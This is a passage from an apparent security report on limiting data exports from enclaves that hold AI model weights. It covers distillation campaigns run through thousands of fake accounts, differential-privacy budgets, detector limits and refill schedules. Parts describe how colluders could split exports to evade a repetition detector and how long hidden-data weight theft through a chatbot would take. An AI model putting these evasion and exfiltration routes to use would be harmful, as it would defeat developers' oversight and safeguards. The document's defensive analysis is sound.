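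The team had also offered a defence, which the blogger dswalter quotes in *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*. Its paper had five authors, so if the rule applied to each person, the team could have submitted about 260 times. dswalter objects that this reading would encourage teams to recruit collaborators to get more submissions, and that no other team seems to have understood the rule that way. An export allowance for each researcher creates the same incentive, even if every researcher is honest, because a project that needs more data can add researchers.

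### Thousands of accounts for one model

The campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 were much larger. They aimed at distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often distill their own models, but Anthropic accuses Chinese AI companies of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers in bulk from Claude, which it does not offer commercially in China.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed over 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 accounts, to three companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

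*Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic also accused operators linked to Alibaba. Anthropic counted nearly 25,000 fake accounts and over 28.8 million exchanges in a letter to US lawmakers, according to *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* (Kanchwala).

By September, the list had grown to seven companies. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

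Dividing exchanges by accounts shows how modest the use of a single account can look.

| Campaign, as Anthropic describes it | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 |
| Alibaba, reported in June | nearly 25,000 | over 28.8 million | about 1,150 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 270 |
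| Moonshot, ten days of relayed customer requests | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 56 |

In the Moonshot case, accounts averaged fewer than six requests a day, which many ordinary users exceed. At Alibaba's peak, each account averaged over 800 exchanges a day. So a limit on each account would have slowed some of these campaigns but hardly affected others.

If Claude's replies in the Alibaba campaign averaged a thousand tokens, and each token carried about 1.4 bits, as in Rinberg and colleagues' best compression of chat text, the 151 million replies contained roughly 26 gigabytes of information. That is a fifth of the payload in the running example, though the real replies may have been much longer or shorter. Anthropic also reports that distillation brought significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A coalition that wants a good imitation of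 a model may therefore need much less data than one that wants the weights.

An enclave with a thousand vetted users would not admit 24,000 fake ones, but programmes that make access easier for researchers also attract impostors. Anthropic said in its February statement that the accounts most commonly exploited were those for education, security research and start-ups, and it tightened verification for all three.

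### Releases that gain nothing from pooling

A designer can make collusion pointless instead of trying to prevent it. *Private Lossless Multiple Release* (Andersson, Retschmeier and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use differential privacy to give the same statistic to people with different levels of clearance, so that a colluding group learns no more than its best-informed member.

Suppose a trusted analyst may see a count with noise of variance 1 (the average squared error), and a less trusted one may see it with noise of variance 4. If the two noises are independent, the analysts can combine their answers into a weighted average with a variance of 0.8, which is more accurate than either was allowed to see. Making the rough answer by adding further noise of variance 3 to the accurate one prevents this. The trusted analyst could have added that noise themselves, so also seeing the rough answer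 gives them no more information about the count.

The method also works if the rough answer goes out first. The system then takes a fresh measurement with noise of variance 4/3 and releases a weighted average, with three quarters of the weight on the fresh measurement and one quarter on the old answer. This average has a variance of exactly 1. For a level of accuracy between two earlier releases, the system mixes those two releases with some new noise. Analysts at the same level all receive the same number, so averaging four of their rough answers leaves the variance at 4, whereas averaging four independent rough answers would reduce it to 1.

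The privacy loss of a coalition is then the largest loss among its members instead of the sum. The system must store its earlier answers for this to work. Andersson and colleagues prove that the method works for Gaussian, Laplace and Poisson noise, and for any other family of noise in which adding more noise can turn an accurate answer into a rougher one of the same kind.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release*, prove that this is impossible with discrete Gaussian noise, which follows a version of the bell curve restricted to whole numbers. They formally define the goal as ensuring that, for every group of recipients, the combined answers have a privacy loss no greater than the largest ε in the group. A stricter version requires that, for any two neighbouring datasets, some member of the group can produce everybody's answers by processing their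 own.

Wang and colleagues also explain the drawback of a simpler method, in which the system gives one person a noisy answer and gives the next person that answer plus another noisy one to average with it. The two would gain nothing by colluding, but the average would be less accurate than necessary. With Laplace noise, the average of four answers at a quarter of ε each has four times the variance of one answer at the full ε.

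These methods all assume that the analysts ask the same question. When analysts ask different questions, their losses add up as before, and most researchers in an enclave run different experiments.

### Nested and identical exports

The nearest equivalent for exact exports is nesting, in which the enclave makes each smaller export entirely from a larger one. If one researcher receives a table with three decimal places and another receives the same table cut to one decimal place, the second table adds no information to the first. There are only as many possible pairs of tables as there are possible larger tables, so a total for the whole model needs to count only the larger table, plus a few bits to record who received which version.

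Rounding can break the nesting if the enclave rounds each export from the original score. Suppose one researcher gets a score rounded to one decimal place and another gets it rounded to a whole number. A score of 2.46 becomes 2.5 for the first and 2 for the second, while 2.52 becomes 2.5 and 3. By pooling their exports, the two can tell these scores apart, which they couldn't do from the 2.5 alone and which the rules for a single export wouldn't allow. The enclave can avoid this by rounding the one-decimal score to get the whole number, or by cutting off digits instead of rounding.

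Identical exports reduce the total even more. The enclave could publish a common package each month, such as the activations for an agreed list of sentences, and keep individual allowances small. If each researcher still received 100 megabytes a month, but 90 of them came from the common package, a thousand researchers would together export 90 megabytes of common data and 10 gigabytes of individual data per month. The time needed to export as much data as the payload contains would rise from 1.25 months to just over a year. If 99 of the 100 megabytes were common, it would rise to nine and a half years.

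The researchers would have to agree on what goes into the package, which is feasible for a shared benchmark or a set of standard measurements but not for a new idea. Many would also object that a common package would show rivals what they are working on. Hsu, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *Differential Privacy for the Analyst via Private Equilibrium Computation*, study this problem among competing market researchers who query the same consumer database. One of their methods releases to all the analysts a single artificial database that gives approximate answers to nearly everybody's questions. It also hides any one question from the other analysts, even if all of them collude or one of them registers several accounts. The method works for statistics about many people, where small errors are acceptable. Nobody has shown how to make an artificial set of activations that a thousand researchers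 could use to answer different questions about one model.

A less ambitious option is to let researchers keep an export to themselves for a few months and then add it to a common library. Later researchers who want the same data would take a copy, adding almost nothing to the model's total. Because the library would make publication the normal way to pool exports, this option only makes sense if the total for the whole model is already low enough for pooling to be acceptable.

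### What detection can establish

Burnat also built a detector that estimates the size of a coalition. It groups accounts whose queries are very similar and reports the largest group. He tested it on 30 simulated accounts, of which 2, 5, 10 or 20 were colluding. The colluders sent identical queries, slightly altered copies, or queries from a set of five paraphrases. In all 2,400 trials, the detector found the exact number of colluders. When nobody was colluding, it raised a false alarm 4 percent of the time.

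These results give little evidence of how well the detector would work against a careful coalition. Burnat acknowledges that colluders who make their queries different enough will escape it. The honest accounts in his tests also sent random queries, whereas real researchers in the same field often ask similar questions, so false alarms would probably be more common in practice.

The detector checks for repetition, which is the wrong sign of collusion in an enclave. Colluders repeat a question when the answers are noisy, so that they can average out the noise. Those stealing weights through exact exports gain nothing from repetition and should each export a different piece. The detector would therefore rate two honest researchers who replicate each other's work as more suspicious than two thieves who had divided up the model.

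A detector can establish a minimum size for a coalition, but not a maximum. Pooling happens after the exports leave the enclave, where the enclave cannot observe it. If an intruder later steals two strangers' files from the same server, the strangers have done nothing together that any detector could notice. Burnat therefore calculates his privacy guarantee from a maximum coalition size that the operator declares in advance, and uses the detector only to catch obvious violations. The guarantee fails if the real coalition is larger than the declared maximum. An operator who declares a maximum of one can pass the audit easily without proving anything about collusion.

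How much each researcher may export depends heavily on the declared maximum number of colluders. In the running example, a maximum of 20 would allow each person just under 6.25 gigabytes over the model's lifetime, while a maximum of a thousand would allow just under 125 megabytes. Only the maximum of a thousand requires no assumption about who talks to whom or where they store their files.

Detection still has practical value. Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign while it was under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Synchronised activity and shared payment methods revealed many of DeepSeek's accounts, although Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise because its accounts were varied. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. ImageNet's organisers noticed Baidu's pattern only after five and a half months.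 That would be too late in an enclave, where the worst case takes 38 days.

Splitting the activity between providers makes it even harder to detect. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) summarises a joint warning about distillation that three US agencies issued on 8 September 2026. According to the defence association AFCEA, the agencies found that the China-based companies spread their requests over several cloud providers and resellers, and recommended that model providers share information. Likewise, if a developer puts the same model in two enclaves, the enclaves' operators would need to combine their records to calculate total exports.

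### What identity checks and contracts add

Identity checks stop one person from posing as thirty. They make the number of accounts an upper limit on the number of people, which a detector cannot do. Anthropic now requires some suspicious users to prove who they are and bans those who fail. It also tries to trace groups of accounts to the organisation behind them, so it can act against all the accounts at once.

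But a coalition of real people passes every identity check. If ImageNet had allowed only one account per person, Baidu's five authors could have made ten submissions a week, or more than 230 over the period. The rule would have prevented the burst in March but still allowed the total of 200. Anthropic says the resellers often use stolen credentials, which identity checks also do little to stop because the accounts belong to real customers.

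Contracts can specify in advance whether a limit applies to a person or a team, which Baidu and ImageNet disputed afterwards. They can also require researchers to declare collaborations, delete raw exports when a project ends, and accept that their whole institution will lose access if somebody breaks the rules. These terms give a university that depends on the enclave a strong reason to comply, but not a company that is already violating a supplier's terms through thousands of false accounts.

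Contracts can also reduce accidental pooling. They could require researchers to publish charts and summary tables instead of raw activations, which would leave less for a stranger to collect, and to store exports separately, which would limit what one break-in could yield. The enclave's operator would have to inspect the researchers' own computers to check whether they complied with either requirement.

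## Whether to charge the person, the project, the institution or the model

The scope of an export budget is the unit it applies to, and the obvious choices are a person, a project, an institution or the model. An operator who limits exports per researcher has to guess how many researchers might pool their exports. A single total for the model avoids the guess, but one busy team could quickly use up everybody's allowance. An enclave can also use all four budgets at once and count every export against each. Only the model's total limits the leak no matter who cooperates. The other three determine who gets to use that total and who is accountable for its use.

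### What each scope is good for

A personal budget makes one person answerable for each export and limits what a thief can export with one stolen account. In the running example, a thief with one researcher's login gets at most 100 megabytes a month. Hurel and colleagues describe a case, reported by Google in August 2025, in which attackers stole the login tokens of Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and used them to copy large volumes of data. Those tokens belonged to a program, so automated accounts in an enclave need budgets too, each with a named person responsible.

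A project budget can be set to match what each project needs to export. A team that compares test scores may export a few kilobytes, while a team that studies activations may want gigabytes, so giving every researcher the same allowance would leave the first team with more than it can use and the second with too little. Hurel and colleagues recommend limiting evaluators' access to a defined evaluation and ending it on a set date. A project budget limits exports in the same way, because any unused allowance lapses when the project ends. But somebody has to judge what each project needs, and every applicant has a reason to overstate it.

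Charging exports to the institution fits the controls that Hurel and colleagues list, which assume that a contract or memorandum governs access and make the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for screening staff, storing results safely and reporting breaches. The institution also runs the servers where its researchers' exports collect. If it may export 1.25 gigabytes over the model's lifetime, a thief who copies those servers gets at most that much exported data.

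A budget for the model can bound the total leak only if it includes exports by the developer's own staff, files that leave on physical media, and exports from any second enclave that holds the same weights. Even then, one user could use up the whole budget. Suppose the lifetime total is half the payload, or 62.5 gigabytes, which is enough for about 1.9 million sets of activations. If the model has 100 stages, one honest experiment that saved every activation for a text of 19,000 words would use all of it.

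### Five awkward cases

People change jobs, share projects and hire contractors, and each of these can put a charge in the wrong place.

| Case | Personal budget | Project budget | Institutional budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher has two affiliations | Works if the ledger identifies people, not accounts | Works | The researcher can charge whichever institution has more left |
| A researcher changes employer | The record follows the researcher | The old project keeps the charge | The new employer may gain files that its total leaves out |
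| A subcontractor does the work | Every new person brings a new allowance | Works | One subcontractor may hold exports from several clients |
| Several institutions share a project | Each member pays for their own exports | Works | Splitting the charge understates what each institution holds |
| An institution adds staff to gain allowance | The allowance grows with each hire | Splitting one project into two has the same effect | No gain, unless it sets up a second institution |

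None of this affects the model's total, which is the same whoever receives a file. The institutional budget works least well, because it is meant to limit what one organisation holds, but files move between organisations.

If a researcher has two affiliations and both institutions could end up storing the export, the safe rule is to charge both. The same applies to joint projects. If three partners each receive the same 30-megabyte file, each should be charged the full 30 megabytes rather than a third of it, while the model's total rises by 30. The institutions' totals then add up to more than the model's total, which does no harm. Cooperation does use up more of the partners' combined allowance, but they can reduce this by sending the raw data to only one of them.

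Hurel and colleagues include data destruction and offboarding procedures among their controls. If a researcher takes old exports to a new employer despite these controls, the new employer's total should include them. One person's share of a 62.5-gigabyte total is only 62.5 megabytes, but an institution that hired ten researchers from elsewhere could gain 625 megabytes, half as much again as its own share.

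Zhang and He (2023) make a suggestion that is useful for subcontractors in *DProvDB*, a design for databases that several analysts query under differential privacy. When an analyst temporarily delegates access to somebody with fewer rights, the system could charge the analyst who delegated it. In an enclave, this would stop a team from gaining allowance by outsourcing. The subcontractor still needs a total of its own, because a firm that works for five institutions may hold exports from all of them. Such firms can also be careless. Hurel and colleagues mention an Anthropic contractor that left a folder of instructions for fine-tuning work open to anyone.

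Baidu's team argued that five authors were entitled to five ImageNet allowances. If a contract fixes an institution's share, the institution gains nothing by adding names, but it must negotiate for a larger share even when it has a good reason to grow.

### How separate budgets fail without collusion

The most relevant formal work on scope comes from web advertising. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, is drafting a way for advertisers to count how many people bought something after seeing an advertisement, without tracking individuals. The browser keeps a private record of the advertisements a person has seen. When the person buys something, the shop asks the browser for an encrypted report. The browser deducts the privacy loss from a budget before handing over the report. An aggregation service then combines many reports and releases only totals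 with random noise added.

*Cookie Monster* (Tholoniat, Kostopoulou and colleagues, 2024) described the earlier design, in which each site that requested reports had its own budget. It was well known that colluding sites could combine their budgets. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proved that separate budgets can fail even without collusion, and identified two ways this can happen.

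A party can learn a secret through other parties' queries if the data changes in response to earlier answers. Suppose the secret is whether a certain record is in a dataset. A hundred parties each ask for a noisy count of that record at ε = 1, and an outside process adds a new record each time an answer exceeds one half. About 30 answers exceed one half if the secret record is absent, and about 70 do if it is present, so the dataset grows by that many records. Another party then asks for the total number of records, with noise that is typically about 1, and can easily tell the two cases apart.

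That last party spent only ε = 1 and never saw anybody else's answers. In the worst case its real privacy loss is

1 + 100 × 0.37 ≈ 38

When ε is 1, each of the other parties adds 0.37, so the excess grows in proportion to their number. On the web this can happen without anyone planning it. The advertisement a news site shows depends on an auction, the bids depend on what advertisers learned from earlier measurements, and the winning advertisement becomes new data.

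The other failure comes from adding a shared limit on top of the separate ones, and it happens even if the data never change. A hundred parties again ask a noisy question, and only those who get a high answer use more budget on a follow-up. About 30 of them follow up if the record is absent and about 70 if it is present. Suppose the shared budget still has room for a newcomer's request after 50 follow-ups, but not after 51. If the record is present, the system almost always refuses the newcomer. If it is absent, the chance of a refusal is below one in a thousand. A refusal therefore reveals that the record is present, even though the newcomer received no data.

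Most people run a small test first and a larger one only if the result looks interesting, so this leak doesn't require a conspiracy either. At ε = 1, the proof that the excess grows with the number of parties applies when there are at least 18 other parties.

Both problems disappear if the guarantee covers all parties jointly, because information that travelled through the data or the refusal then counts towards the budget. Tholoniat and colleagues therefore rely on one global budget for the privacy guarantee and use the separate budgets only to divide it sensibly.

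### How fake parties drain a shared budget

A global budget creates a different problem because anyone who can spend it can also waste it. Domain names are cheap, so a malicious site could record advertisements for a string of fake shops and redirect a visitor's browser through all of them, with each shop requesting a report. In the settings that Tholoniat and colleagues tested, each party could spend 1 and the shared budget was 8, so eight fake shops could empty it in one visit. A real shop would then receive blank reports.

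The simple remedies don't work well. A cap on the number of requests penalises honest sites, since many requests use no budget. A cap on how fast the budget can fall stops a sudden attack but not a slow one.

Big Bird instead sets quotas on both sites involved in a legitimate measurement, the one that shows the advertisement and the one that makes the sale. It also lets each deliberate user action, such as a click, bring in only two or three new sites, so an attacker with a thousand domains needs many real clicks to use them all.

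For example, a person sees an advertisement for shoes on a news site one week and on a blog the next, then buys the shoes in the third week. The shop and an advertising company each request a report, and each report deducts 0.1 for each of the first two weeks.

| Budget for the first week | Before | After both reports |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's own budget | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Advertising company's own budget | 0.5 | 0.4 |
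| Shared budget | 4 | 3.8 |
| Quota of the news site, which showed the advertisement | 2 | 1.8 |
| Quota of the shop, which made the sale | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The second week works the same way, except that the charge goes to the blog's quota instead of the news site's. If any budget is too low, the browser leaves that week's data out of the report and deducts nothing. Otherwise, it could deduct from a party's budget for data that another limit then blocked.

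Tholoniat and colleagues tested the design on records from the advertising company Criteo, covering 1.4 million devices and 526 advertisers. They simulated an attacker who controlled ten of the busiest sites and 25 fake domains. The table gives the median error in the figures that honest advertisers received.

| Protection | Attack | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets only | Yes | 5.2% |
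| Shared budget without quotas | No | 5.2% |
| Shared budget without quotas | Yes | 48.5% |
| Shared budget with quotas | Yes | 5.5% |
| Shared budget with quotas | Yes, by an attacker who knows every remaining quota | 28.6% |

Separate budgets look excellent here only because there is no shared budget to use up, and they don't provide the privacy guarantee. The all-knowing attacker is probably unrealistic on the web, but limiting each action to one new site reduced the error to 10 percent or less even against that attacker.

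Quota size matters a lot. A limit of 0.5 on sites that show advertisements blocked honest reports and raised the error to 14 percent even without an attack. A limit of 5 let the ordinary attacker through, and the error was about 20 percent. Limits of 1 to 2 worked well.

The drafters of the web standard have since adopted the algorithm and added a section on what separate budgets cannot guarantee.

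### What carries over to a fixed file of weights

The failure caused by changing data mostly doesn't arise in an enclave, because the weights stay the same whatever researchers find. It could arise if the developer retrained the model after reading their reports, or if researchers saved fine-tuned versions in the enclave where others could study them.

Refusals can leak information about any secret, fixed or not. For example, evaluators might run a quick check for a dangerous capability and order long, export-heavy tests only if the result is worrying. If those tests use up the shared budget, a researcher at an unrelated institution whose export is refused can guess what the evaluators found.

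A ledger that counts bits can easily handle this by charging one extra bit per request to record whether the enclave granted it, which keeps the personal count correct. There is no such easy fix for a personal ε that protects a short secret. Whether a customer's documents were in the training data, for example, is a single bit, so one refusal could reveal it.

The operator can also prevent the leak altogether by setting separate budgets that add up to no more than the model's total. The shared limit then never blocks anybody, and each refusal depends only on the record of the person or institution that asked. The proof does not apply in this case, because it requires a shared budget smaller than the sum of the separate ones.

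Fake parties are less of a worry when the developer vets every user, but the model's total can still run out, either through an honest bulk export like the one above or because somebody uses it up with junk exports to block other people's work. Quotas for institutions and people limit the damage in the same way as Big Bird's quotas for sites. An enclave has no clicks to count, so it would have to tie new quotas to something hard to fake in bulk, such as a signed contract or an approved project. A malicious researcher can still use up their own institution's allowance and block their colleagues there, but the other 49 institutions can carry on.

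One part of the method does not suit weights. Tholoniat and colleagues derive the shared budget from measurements of how much ordinary use requires. Covering 85 percent of devices took a budget of 8, and covering 99 percent took 32. The total for a model has to come from the size of the payload, and researchers' demand has to fit within it, even when that is inconvenient.

W3C's *Attribution Level 1* has a rule worth copying. When a person clears the data for one site, the browser deletes that site's budget records but leaves the global budget alone, so that budget already used "is not forgotten". Likewise, when a researcher's account closes or an institution leaves, the model's total should still include every bit they exported.

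### A limit for each analyst under a common cap

DProvDB shows how a ledger with several scopes can work in practice. Zhang and He were concerned that an outsider who asked first could use up the whole privacy budget before a trusted insider asked anything. Their system keeps a table with a row for each analyst and a column for each view, which is a prepared summary of part of the data, such as the number of people of each age. Each row and each column has a limit, and so does the whole table. When an analyst sends a query, the system answers only if the answer would not exceed any of these limits.

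Much like Andersson and colleagues, Zhang and He limit what colluders can learn from one view by producing every analyst's answer from a single hidden noisy copy that is more accurate than the answers. With six analysts, this method answered roughly two to four times as many queries as adding independent noise for each analyst.

They offer two ways to divide the cap among analysts, who each have a privilege level from 1 to 10:

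share = cap × own level ÷ sum of all levels

share = cap × own level ÷ highest level

With a cap of 10 and two analysts at levels 1 and 4, the first formula gives them 2 and 8, and the second gives them 2.5 and 10. The second pair of shares adds up to 12.5, which is acceptable because the analysts' noisy copies overlap. The second formula also lets new analysts join later without changing anybody's share, whereas the first requires a complete list of analysts at the start.

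For exact exports, only dividing by the sum is safe. The second formula would give each of fifty equally ranked institutions the model's entire total, and their files need not overlap. But dividing by the sum requires an operator who wants to admit new institutions later to keep some of the total unassigned.

Tholoniat and colleagues name DProvDB among the systems that overlooked that refusals can leak information. That criticism applies to the limit for each analyst, not to the overall cap, and it does not hold when the analysts' shares add up to the cap and nothing else blocks a request.

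Zhang and He also discuss a looser arrangement, in which the administrator maps which analysts might collude and gives each separate group the whole budget. An enclave that trusted its fifty institutions not to collude could export fifty times as much this way, but a thief who stole the exports from all fifty would have fifty times the intended total.

### Dividing the total in the running example

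Suppose the developer expects the model to stay valuable for 24 months and wants one total to last that long. The thousand researchers work for 24,000 person-months between them. Dividing half the payload by that number gives

62.5 GB ÷ 24,000 ≈ 2.6 MB per researcher per month

The activation column uses the example's figure of about 33 kilobytes for one word at one stage.

| Lifetime total for the model | Each institution, 24 months | Each researcher, 24 months | Each researcher, per month | Sets of activations per month |
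|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the payload (62.5 GB) | 1.25 GB | 62.5 MB | 2.6 MB | 79 |
| A tenth (12.5 GB) | 250 MB | 12.5 MB | 521 KB | 15 |
| One percent (1.25 GB) | 25 MB | 1.25 MB | 52 KB | 1 |

The monthly allowance in the example was 100 megabytes, which is 38 times the most generous figure here and about 1,900 times the strictest.

A budget of half the payload leaves a thin margin, because if somebody found a way to compress the model twice as far, the whole model would fit within the budget. With a budget of one percent, the payload estimate could be almost a hundred times too high before a full theft became possible. But that budget allows only 52 kilobytes a month, which is about 8,000 words of plain text, or several times that if the ledger counts predictable text at less than its full size. Researchers could export reports, tables and a few compact charts, but the allowance is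 almost useless for studying raw activations outside the enclave. An operator who chooses the one percent limit is in effect deciding that interpretability research will happen inside the enclave.

Few people need the same amount every month, so the averages would make poor limits for individuals. A better arrangement nests the budgets. The model's 62.5 gigabytes are a hard limit. Each institution gets a fixed share and divides it among its projects. Each person has a monthly ceiling well above the average, perhaps 10 megabytes, mainly to limit what someone could export with a stolen account. An export can leave the enclave only if it fits within all four budgets, and the ledger then charges all four in one step.

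At 10 megabytes a month each, 20 researchers could ask for 4.8 gigabytes over 24 months, almost four times their institution's share. This is less worrying than it sounds because the institution's own limit still holds, and researchers who are refused learn only that their colleagues have exported a lot, which they could find out by asking them.

### Large and small institutions

Real institutions differ in size. Suppose that ten of the fifty have 60 researchers each and the other forty have ten each, which still makes a thousand, and that the operator holds a tenth of the 62.5 gigabytes in reserve and divides the remaining 56.25.

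| Rule | Large institution | Per researcher there | Small institution | Per researcher there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1.13 GB | 19 MB | 1.13 GB | 113 MB |
| By number of researchers | 3.38 GB | 56 MB | 563 MB | 56 MB |
| Half equally, half by number | 2.25 GB | 38 MB | 844 MB | 84 MB |

A small institution can fairly argue that a study needs the same charts whether the institution has ten staff or sixty, while a large one can argue that it runs more studies. Zhang and He define fairness to mean that analysts should consume in proportion to their privilege level, but this doesn't settle the matter because somebody still has to assign the levels.

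An institution could also increase its share by registering researchers who don't need access, if shares depend on head count, or by splitting up, if every institution gets an equal share. For example, if one of the large institutions registered as six small ones, its combined equal shares would rise from 1.1 gigabytes to just over 6, leaving less for everyone else. The mixed rule weakens both incentives without removing either. Fixing the head count when the contract is signed and treating organisations under common ownership as one institution would help more. The model's total doesn't change in any of these cases, so the harm is to other researchers and not to the secrecy of the weights.

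It may be better to allocate part of the total by need rather than size. The operator could give each institution a modest basic share and let projects apply for the rest, with applications judged by reviewers who don't work for any of the applicants. Small institutions with one demanding project would gain most.

### Promising more than the total

Many researchers will never use their full allowance. Fixed shares leave that part of the budget unused, so an operator may be tempted to promise shares that add up to more than the total. Zhang and He tested this by raising the limits of two analysts while leaving the overall cap in place. In one setting, raising the limits 1.9-fold instead of 1.3-fold let the system answer over 15 percent more queries but lowered its fairness score by around 10 percent.

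Suppose the enclave serves fifty institutions with equal shares, and each is independently as likely to use its whole share as none of it. The chance that demand exceeds the total is about 0.8 percent if the operator promises one and a half times the total, and 44 percent if it promises twice the total.

Different teams' demand for exports is unlikely to be independent. A surprising result or a conference deadline can lead many teams to study the same model in the same month. Researchers who hear that the budget is running low also have a reason to export what they can while it lasts, even if they don't need it. The model's hard limit keeps the weights as safe as before, but researchers who waited will be unable to use their allowance.

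Overbooking between institutions also makes refusals informative again, because one institution's request can fail as a result of another's use of the budget. The operator can limit this by checking at fixed dates how much of the budget is unused and reassigning part of it. Researchers then learn one rounded figure every few months instead of tracking the budget as it changes. Fixed shares with occasional reassignment seem better than open overbooking, at least until an operator has about a year of records showing how people use their allowances.

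### A reserve for urgent safety work

A budget that runs out in month 20 could stop an evaluator from exporting evidence of a serious danger in month 21. The reserve in the example holds 6.25 gigabytes for such cases, or 125 megabytes under the one-percent total.

A ten-page warning is about 30 kilobytes of text, so even the smaller reserve would hold some 4,000 such warnings. Hurel and colleagues propose contracts that oblige evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous dual-use capabilities within a set number of hours. Much of the evidence can stay in the enclave, because the developer's staff can inspect the raw data there. A large reserve is useful mainly when outsiders, such as a government institute or another developer with a similar model, need that data and cannot come in to see it.

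Deciding who may open the reserve is harder. A thief will describe every export as urgent, so researchers shouldn't be able to draw on it without approval. If the developer has to approve each use, it can block embarrassing evidence. One compromise would let an independent body release a fixed amount on its own authority, perhaps 10 megabytes per incident, and require the developer's agreement for anything larger. The operator should publish the reserve's balance only after a delay, because other users would infer from a sudden drop that somebody had found something alarming.

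## When a spent budget may be refilled

Once a budget runs out, honest research stops along with theft, so an operator will soon want to refill it. Many services refill theirs every day or every month. The counting bound doesn't justify doing this with weights, because it covers everything that has ever left the enclave, and people still have what they exported in earlier months.

### The date when a refilled budget fails

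Suppose the operator refills the model's budget B in full every P months. A coalition that uses each allowance as soon as it can will have exported as much data as a payload of size K after

P × (K/B − 1) months, with K/B rounded up to a whole number

The formula subtracts 1 because the first allowance is available on the first day. For the 125-gigabyte payload of the running example, it gives these dates:

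| Budget for the whole model | Refilled | Exports can equal the payload after |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5 GB | every 24 months | 24 months |
| 62.5 GB | every 12 months | 12 months |
| 12.5 GB | every month | 9 months |
| 1.25 GB | every month | 99 months (8.25 years) |
| 125 MB | every month | 999 months (83 years) |

The first row is the half-payload total from the allocation example. Refilling that budget once, at the end of its 24 months, is enough to bring the total to a full payload.

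The dates for the smallest budgets look safe only if the payload stays the same size. If better compression halved the payload every year, it would be down to 31.25 gigabytes after two years. By then, 25 monthly allowances of 1.25 gigabytes would have become available, exactly enough to export it, so the theft could finish after 24 months instead of 99.

Brown and colleagues do a similar calculation for a public chatbot, where each user can receive a new batch of text every day. The number of days a theft takes is

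T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model, c the fraction that remains after compression, E the data each user receives per day, N the number of accounts the thief controls, and s the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. The estimates are a model of 1.8 trillion parameters compressed 32-fold, and up to 200,000 accounts that each receive ten pages of text a day, a tenth of which can carry hidden data. At those values, the theft takes about 188 days, compared with 6,000 for the uncompressed model. If each user also receives one image a day, stealing the compressed model takes under four days.

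Brown and colleagues assume that the thief has a 0.1 percent chance of being discovered each day. At that rate, the thief would have about an 83 percent chance of going unnoticed for 188 days, but only a 0.2 percent chance of going unnoticed for 6,000 days.

### Two allowances in two days

A budget that refills on a fixed date also lets researchers spend two budgets in quick succession. In the running example, a researcher could export 100 megabytes on 31 January and another 100 on 1 February. If all thousand researchers did this, 200 gigabytes would leave in two days, well over the payload. The earlier estimate of 38 days assumed that exports leave at a steady rate. An egress cap of 0.3 megabits per second would enforce that rate, but a cap set higher to allow for busy days would not.

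A rolling window removes the burst by limiting each researcher to 100 megabytes of exports in any 30-day period. Before each export, the ledger adds the size of the new file to what the researcher has exported in the previous 30 days, and blocks the file if the total would exceed the limit. Someone who exports 60 megabytes on 10 January and 40 on 25 January can export another 60 from 9 February and another 40 from 24 February.

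A rolling window requires the ledger to record the date of every export, which it should do anyway. The window spreads exports more evenly over time, but over ten years it lets out about as much as monthly refills do, so it can't replace a limit on the lifetime total.

### LinkedIn's monthly refill

Some services have a better reason to refill a budget than the arrival of a set date. LinkedIn built one that told marketers which articles particular groups of members, such as chief executives in India, were reading. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) describes how the service protected members with noise and gave each analyst two budgets.

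The information budget was 3,000 units. In the most general kind of query, each article and its noisy count together used two units, so the budget covered about 1,500 articles. The call budget allowed 30 queries that search an open-ended list. Both budgets refilled on the first of each month.

LinkedIn first let trusted partners use the service without enforcing any limit and recorded their usage. It found that an information budget of 3,000 would leave more than 93 percent of users unaffected, and a call budget of 30 more than 95 percent. It also checked its settings against attacks. For example, an analyst who asked the same question on each of 30 days and averaged the answers would have about an 11 percent chance of finding the true count.

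Rogers and colleagues consider a refill acceptable if the service replaces its data about as often as it refills the budget, so that a member's data "does not remain constant". LinkedIn added data every day and deleted it after 30 days. By the time an analyst received a third monthly budget, every record that could have been queried under the first had been deleted.

Under the second budget, a record from 15 January stays in the data until 14 February, so an analyst can use January's budget on it and then February's. The monthly guarantee had an ε of 34.9, so by simple addition the privacy loss for that record could reach 69.8. A rolling 30-day budget would have kept it to 34.9, because no record stays in the data longer than that. Even 34.9 lets the odds change by a factor of more than a quadrillion, so in practice members depended more on the noise and the attack tests than on the formal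 total.

Refilling the budget also protects individual records better than it protects people. A member who reads about the same illness every month creates new records each time, and all of them are evidence of the same fact about that member.

### Apple's daily refill

Apple began using differential privacy in 2016 to collect data such as which emoji people type. The device adds noise to each report before sending it. Apple did not say how much privacy loss it allowed, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked it out by reverse-engineering the software (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017).

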